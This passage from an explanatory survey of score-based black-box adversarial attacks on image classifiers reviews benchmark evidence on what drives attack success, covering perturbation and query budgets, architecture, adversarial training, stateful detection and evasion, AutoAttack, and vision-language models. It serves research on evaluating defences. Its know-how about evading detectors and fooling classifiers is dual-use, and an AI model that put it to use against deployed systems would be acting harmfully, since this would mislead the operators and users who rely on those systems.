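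The operator can respond by lowering the similarity needed to trigger an alarm, but this flags more innocent users. A security camera, for example, may submit thousands of nearly identical frames. *Query Provenance Analysis* attributes both the false alarms and the weakness against disguised queries to comparing a new query with one earlier query at a time.

Attackers can also spread their queries over time. Qin and colleagues note that the operator then has to store and search a much longer query history, which takes a lot of storage and computation.

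*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) adds a second check to reduce false alarms. The detector first finds groups of similar queries, using secret random choices that make it harder to plan in advance how to disguise the queries. It then checks how the classifier's scores change from one query to the next. Each query in a search depends on earlier answers, so the scores should follow a pattern over time. The operator has these scores even if users see only labels.

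The paper assumes that the scores of ordinary camera frames vary independently over time. This is doubtful for a slow-moving scene, where one frame's scores should closely resemble the previous frame's. Even so, in tests with SimBA, Square Attack and two label-only attacks, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, the detector caught up to 100% of the attacks and raised false alarms in at most 6% of harmless cases, compared with 97% and 42% for an earlier detector. It also remained effective against an attack designed to stay below the similarity threshold.

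A false alarm rate of 6% could still be too high for a busy service. If one in 10,000 query sequences were an attack and the test results carried over to ordinary traffic, the detector would raise about 600 false alarms for every real attack it caught. An operator could hardly ban every flagged account, but might slow those accounts down or send them only labels while checking further.

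## The comparative evidence on when score-guided attacks succeed

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced an attack or a defence, written by researchers who also chose the networks, the budgets and the methods for comparison. Benchmarks that run many attacks under the same conditions give a better idea of which conditions matter. *BlackboxBench* covers 59 attacks in 14,950 evaluations, but only 988 of these, about 7%, involve score-based attacks. Another 630 involve label-only attacks, and the remaining 13,332 transfer attacks.

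The 16 score-based attacks were tested on six CIFAR-10 networks and eight ImageNet networks. Five of these 14 networks were adversarially trained. The ImageNet test set had 1,000 photographs, one from each class. The usual perturbation budget was 0.03 under the L-infinity norm or 3 under the L2 norm. Untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries, and targeted attacks up to 100,000.

### The best attack, with and without a surrogate

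*BlackboxBench* ranks MCG first for both untargeted and targeted attacks, with P-RGF close behind. Both methods use a surrogate model. Among the attacks that don't, Square Attack is the best random search, and SignHunter is the best of those the benchmark classifies as gradient estimators.

Fu and colleagues tested Dashed Line Defense using only Square Attack and its variants. They cite the same benchmark for the claim that Square Attack is the strongest score-based attack available. They most likely meant attacks that don't use a surrogate, although neither paper includes that qualification. MCG can supply the starting point for Square Attack, so it isn't a rival search in the usual sense.

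In *BlackboxBench*'s targeted tests against adversarial training, input noise and AAA, MCG's success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than against an undefended ResNet-50. The tests did not include Dashed Line, but they suggest that a defence tested only against Square Attack may look stronger than it would against an attacker with a good surrogate.

The benchmark dates the big improvement in score-based attacks to 2022, when methods that combine scores with a surrogate began to both raise success rates and cut query counts. But it puts P-RGF and the Subspace Attack, both from 2019, in the same category, so the idea is older than its timeline suggests.

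The ranking of attacks doesn't seem to depend on which images are sampled. Five random samples of 1,000 ImageNet images gave the same order, with little variation in success rates or query counts. Success rates should vary little in samples this large. If an attack succeeds on half of all images, its success rate on a random sample of 1,000 typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points. Results for individual images of the same class varied widely, so an average is a weak predictor of how hard any one image will be to attack.

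### Giving every attacker the same information

A ranking can also mislead if one attacker knows more than another. *SoK* gives the example of ODS-RGF, which uses the gradients of four surrogate models to choose which directions to test. Its inventors found that it needed about half as many queries as plain Square Attack, which had no surrogate.

For a fairer comparison, Suya, Suri and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first makes an adversarial example that fools the surrogates and submits it to the target. It runs Square Attack only if that example fails.

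| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as ODS-RGF, but the scores probably contributed little to this result. If the images that reached the Square Attack stage needed the usual 2,317 queries each, the first query must have succeeded on about 95% of all images to bring the average down to 117. If those images were harder than usual, that share would be even higher.

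Success rates for untargeted attacks without a surrogate can also overstate how much the scores helped. Square Attack fooled Inception v3 on about 35% of images with its first query, before it had received any feedback, so a 90% success rate in such a test includes many images for which the attacker didn't need the scores. Comparisons are more informative when they report results for the images on which the first query failed.

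How well an attack compares depends on which other attacks it is tested against, even when they all use the same scores. In *SoK*'s test, Square Attack did better than Bayesian optimisation, both for a given number of queries and for a given amount of computing time. Bayesian optimisation ought to suit attackers who can make only a few queries, because it chooses each new query using a statistical model of past results. The result applies to one implementation of Bayesian optimisation. An earlier paper reported higher success with another version, but its code ran extremely slowly and the attack failed when Suya and colleagues tried it.

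The attackers in these studies also tend to have either no useful data or data very similar to the target's. *SoK* classifies attacks by the quality and quantity of the data they start with, and finds no score-based attack designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's. This may be the most common situation in practice. Someone attacking a medical image classifier, for example, could easily download ImageNet but probably couldn't obtain the hospital's scans.

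*SoK* recommends harder tests too, with targeted attacks, smaller perturbations and adversarially trained networks. Its own harder tests used transfer attacks, so they don't measure how well score-guided attacks perform. They do show that easy tests separate methods poorly. Nearly every transfer attack succeeded against ordinary networks when large perturbations were allowed, but against an adversarially trained network the best and worst success rates differed by about 30 percentage points.

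### Perturbation budget

Success rates depend heavily on the size of the allowed change. In *BlackboxBench*'s untargeted tests on ImageNet, Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% with an L-infinity budget of 1/255 to 100% with a budget of 32/255. The corner search by Moon and colleagues rose from 27% to 100%. At the largest budget, every attack except NES (79%) reached 100%.

The choice of attack matters most at intermediate budgets. At 32/255, nearly all the attacks tie because the task is too easy. At 1/255, all of them are limited because few images have an adversarial example that close. According to the benchmark's text, MCG and three other surrogate methods beat the rest at every budget, but MCG's reported success rate at 1/255 is 31%, the same as Square Attack's, so any advantage there must have been very small.

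Successful attacks also take more queries when the perturbation budget is smaller, as the Square Attack paper found on ResNet-50. If a study tests only an L-infinity budget of 0.05, an operator can't use it to determine how many queries an attacker would need to make a less visible change.

Some images resist every attack or take a very large number of queries. *BlackboxBench* attributes this to their distance from the decision boundary, and supports this with maps of the labels around easy and hard images. The explanation is plausible, but the maps are weak evidence for it. Each map is a two-dimensional slice through a space with more than 150,000 dimensions, so a boundary that looks distant on the map may be close in another direction.

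### Query budget

With 10,000 queries, almost all the score-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* achieved high untargeted success rates on ResNet-50. They differed mainly in how many queries they needed to reach those rates. Success rates rose fastest for MCG, P-RGF and two other surrogate methods, and Square Attack was the fastest random search method. AdvFlow, which uses a generative model in its search, eventually succeeded on most images but needed many queries for each.

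Which attack looks best can therefore depend on the query budget. An attacker limited to 100 queries would gain a lot from a surrogate, while one with 10,000 might succeed with or without one. This also makes success rates hard to interpret when they are reported without a query limit.

These counts come from attacks on models running on the experimenters' own computers. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and then tests attacks on cloud services. The attacks were less effective on those services than the research papers had suggested. The paper attributes the difference to several common mistakes in evaluation.

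### Image size

More pixels could make an attack harder, because a full gradient takes more queries to estimate when the image has more values. They could also make it easier, because under an L-infinity budget the attacker can change every additional value. The table shows how far an attacker can move an image in total if every value may change by 0.03.

| Image size | Number of values | Largest possible L2 norm |
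|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 3.3 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 6.7 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 11.6 |
| 400 × 400 | 480,000 | 20.8 |

*BlackboxBench* tested the effect of image size by resizing ImageNet pictures to seven sizes from 32 × 32 to 400 × 400, with the L-infinity budget fixed at 0.03. Attacks succeeded less often on the smaller images. *BlackboxBench* explains that an attacker with fewer values to change may have to move the image further to reach the decision boundary.

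The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Networks designed for large photographs misclassify many 32 × 32 versions, and the success rate excludes those. The remaining pictures are probably the ones the network recognises most easily, which are likely to be harder to attack. Training a separate network for each image size would reduce this problem, though the networks would then differ in other ways.

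The result also depends on the norm. With an L2 budget of 3, a larger image doesn't let the attacker move any further in total, so the advantage in the table disappears. Attacks such as Square Attack also avoid much of the extra searching that a large image requires by changing whole blocks of pixels together.

### Architecture

In *BlackboxBench*, the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Inception v3 was usually in between, but it was as robust as the newer networks against some attacks, including bandits and the corner search.

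The benchmark measures difficulty by dividing the average number of queries by the success rate, which can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose an attack succeeds on every image against network A, using 600 queries on average, and on 10% of images against network B, using 50. The ratio is 600 for A and 500 for B, so A looks harder to attack even though the attack failed on 90% of B's images.

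Fu and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because they report the accuracy remaining after the attack. They ran Square Attack on 1,000 images that each network had classified correctly, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. Without a defence, the convolutional networks WideResNet-50 and RegNet-Y kept 1.6% and 3.1% accuracy. MaxViT-T, which combines convolution with the attention mechanism used in transformers, kept 15.1%.

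Neither study isolates the effect of architecture. The networks that were harder to attack in *BlackboxBench* are also more accurate on ordinary photographs (83.6% for ConvNeXt and 81.1% for ViT-B/16, compared with 76.1% for ResNet-50), and newer networks are often trained with better methods. Either difference could make a search harder.

A score-guided attacker may need more queries against the newer designs, but these still have adversarial examples that an attacker who can compute the exact gradient can find. In *BlackboxBench*'s tests with full access to the model, none of the 12 networks from the ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin families withstood attack.

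Architecture also affects how useful a surrogate is. Adversarial examples usually transferred well between networks of the same family, but transfer between families was less regular. For instance, examples transferred well between ConvNeXt, which uses convolution, and Swin, which is a transformer. An attacker therefore can't choose a good surrogate just by matching the general type of network.

### Adversarial training

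*BlackboxBench* compared adversarial training with defences that distort scores, such as input noise, using targeted attacks on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and up to 100,000 queries. Adversarial training lowered the success rate considerably, but the attacks that still succeeded used about as many queries as against an ordinary ResNet-50. Input noise mainly raised the number of queries and lowered the success rate much less.

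This is probably because adversarial training moves the decision boundary so far from many images that no adversarial example remains within the perturbation budget, however many queries the attacker makes. Noise makes adversarial examples harder to find but doesn't remove them, so an attacker who makes enough queries can still find them.

AAA reduced attack success within fewer queries than either. The benchmark's builders call it an ideal lightweight defence, but they tested it with standard attacks. An attacker who switches direction when the search stalls can remove much of its protection, so the comparison with adversarial training is too favourable to AAA.

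Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate for ordinary users. The undefended ResNet-50 classified 76.1% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 62.8% and 54.5% for two adversarially trained versions.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, shows how much protection the method can give on small images. It ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Wang and colleagues' 2023 entry for CIFAR-10, a large network trained partly on images from a diffusion model, classified 93.25% of unaltered images correctly and kept 70.69% accuracy with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. AutoAttack therefore succeeded on about 24% of the images the network had originally classified correctly. An ordinary network normally loses nearly all its accuracy under the same attack.

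RobustBench's main rankings exclude defences that rely on randomness or block gradients, so they don't measure how well input noise or AAA works. They also measure robustness against attackers with full access to the model. A score-guided attacker would usually do somewhat worse, as Square Attack did against standard adversarial training in the *RayS* comparison.

### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack

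Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack and the difference of logits ratio in the same paper. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks use gradients, and the fourth is Square Attack. An image counts towards a model's accuracy under attack only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail.

Square Attack is used to expose defences that hide their gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the image. Changing a value from 0.62 to 0.621 has no effect, because both round to 0.6. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack can't use it to choose a change. But changing the value to 0.67 makes it round to 0.7, which can change the scores. Square Attack makes changes of this size and uses only the resulting scores. Andriushchenko and colleagues say gradient masking doesn't affect the attack because it doesn't rely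 on local gradients.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that a model needs testing with attacks that work on different principles from those used to train it. Adversarial training often uses gradient attacks, so a model might learn to resist those attacks without becoming robust to others.

An attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than a score-guided one. If a white-box attack does worse than the score-guided Square Attack, the model may look robust only because its gradients are misleading. But a poorly chosen gradient attack can cause the same pattern, as it probably did in Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's tests, so the result is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the defence hides its gradients.

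If Square Attack does no better than the gradient attacks, the result is less informative, because the model may be robust or its scores may mislead Square Attack's search too. On the network trained with feature scattering, for example, Square Attack and the white-box attacks had nearly the same success rates, but the label-only attack RayS fooled the network much more often.

### Targeted attacks

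Targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, are much harder than untargeted attacks, which can produce any wrong label. *BlackboxBench* sets a limit of 100,000 queries for targeted attacks because, with 10,000, most of the attacks it tested would fail to produce even one adversarial example. Untargeted attacks usually succeeded within 10,000 queries.

*SoK*, however, describes the success of targeted attacks with full scores as near-perfect at 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time. Differences in the perturbation budget may explain much of the conflict. *SoK*'s default L-infinity limit is 16/255 (about 0.063), roughly twice the 0.03 in *BlackboxBench*. Square Attack's targeted results on Inception v3, with a budget of 0.05, fit this explanation. *BlackboxBench*'s statement also covers many weaker attacks, not just the best one.

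The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on how researchers choose the target class. *BlackboxBench* uses the class with the median logit, which ranks around 500th of 1,000 on ImageNet. Other studies pick a class at random, so their averages include some targets that are similar to the true class and easy to reach, and others that are nearly impossible. Targeted success rates are comparable only if the targets are equally difficult.

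### Number of classes

There is a simple argument that more classes make untargeted attacks easier. Suppose a classifier gives a cat picture logits of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "fox", so the margin over the runner-up is 1. If the operator adds "lynx" with a logit of 2.7 and nothing else changes, the margin falls to 0.3. A class added this way can reduce the margin or leave it unchanged, but never increase it, so any change to the picture that already produced a wrong label will still produce one.

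For a targeted attack, the argument runs the other way, because each new class is another rival that the target has to beat.

Both conclusions assume that adding classes doesn't change the scores for the existing ones. But a network trained on more classes learns different features, so only experiments can show what happens. Comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet doesn't help much, because ImageNet has much larger images as well as more classes (1,000 instead of 10).

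CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 make a better comparison because their images are the same size. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, plain Square Attack needed less than half as many queries against a CIFAR-100 network as against a CIFAR-10 network. This fits the argument, but the experiments weren't designed to test it, and other differences between the networks may have contributed.

RobustBench allows a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues used the same training method and type of network on both datasets. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for both.

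| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy before | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 43% |

The attack succeeded nearly twice as often with 100 classes, but CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The network may be easier to fool because it has learned each class less well. Most of AutoAttack's successes also come from its gradient-based attacks, so the table is better evidence that adversarial examples exist than that a score-guided search would find them.

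Similarity between classes may matter more than their number. Adding "aircraft carrier" to the cat classifier would hardly help an attacker, while adding "lynx" might help a lot. In one *BlackboxBench* example, successful attacks on a picture of a squirrel changed its label to "beaver", another rodent.

A cleaner experiment would keep the network and images fixed and merge similar labels. An attack that changed the prediction from one dog breed to another would count as a success with the original labels but not with a single "dog" class. The difference in success rates would show how much the finer labels had helped the attack and how many successes were mistakes an ordinary user might not care about.

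### Vision-language models as classifiers

Some vision-language models allow an even more direct test because the operator can add a class without retraining. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, converts an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. To build a classifier, the operator writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The image's similarity to each caption, multiplied by about 100, is that class's logit.

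Suppose a picture has similarities of 0.28 to the "cat" caption, 0.25 to "dog" and 0.20 to "fox". The logits are 28, 25 and 20, and softmax gives "cat" a probability of 0.952. If the operator adds a "lynx" caption with a similarity of 0.27, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.705 and the logit margin falls from 3 to 1. The other three similarities don't change, so the argument about adding classes holds exactly.

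A score-guided attacker can treat this system like any other classifier if it returns the probabilities. Experimenters also need to keep the wording of the captions fixed, because changing "a photo of a cat" to "a photo of a pet" would alter the logits and might move the boundary closer to some pictures and further from others.

A vision-language model that answers in words gives an attacker less information than a model that returns class scores. If the attacker asks it to name the animal in an image and it replies "cat", the attacker learns only the label. A service that also returns the probabilities of alternative answers would provide some of the missing information. Results from attacks that use CLIP's full score vector therefore may not apply to a chatbot, even if both use the same image encoder.

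### Lower bounds on the number of queries

Experiments show how many queries existing attacks use, but a better attack might need fewer. In *Query complexity of adversarial attacks* (2020), Gluch and Urbanke prove a lower bound on the number of queries any attacker needs to do about as well as the best white-box attack. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundary, which is roughly how uncertain the boundary's position remains to someone who knows how the model learns but not which model the training produced.

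A simplified example shows why an attacker who is uncertain about the decision boundary must make queries. Suppose training could have produced any of 1,024 equally likely boundaries, each requiring a different attack. No yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining boundaries, so the attacker needs at least ten answers to be sure of identifying the right one (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

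Scores can carry much more information than yes-or-no answers. A single probability with three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so in principle one or two queries could distinguish all 1,024 boundaries. A bound based on counting labels therefore doesn't automatically apply to an attacker who sees a score vector.

Gluch and Urbanke apply their result to two classical learning algorithms on two artificial tasks, where they can analyse the boundary mathematically. They obtain meaningful guarantees for these cases, and the results suggest that some learning methods are inherently harder to attack with a limited number of queries. Extending the guarantees to a deep network would require calculating how much its boundary could vary, which is very difficult.

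The attacker in the theorem also has a more ambitious goal than most of the attackers in these experiments. It and must match the best white-box attack, which may require detailed knowledge of the decision boundary, whereas fooling a classifier on one photograph requires only one nearby point that the classifier mislabels. A high lower bound for matching the best white-box attack is therefore compatible with Square Attack's success on about a third of images with a single query.
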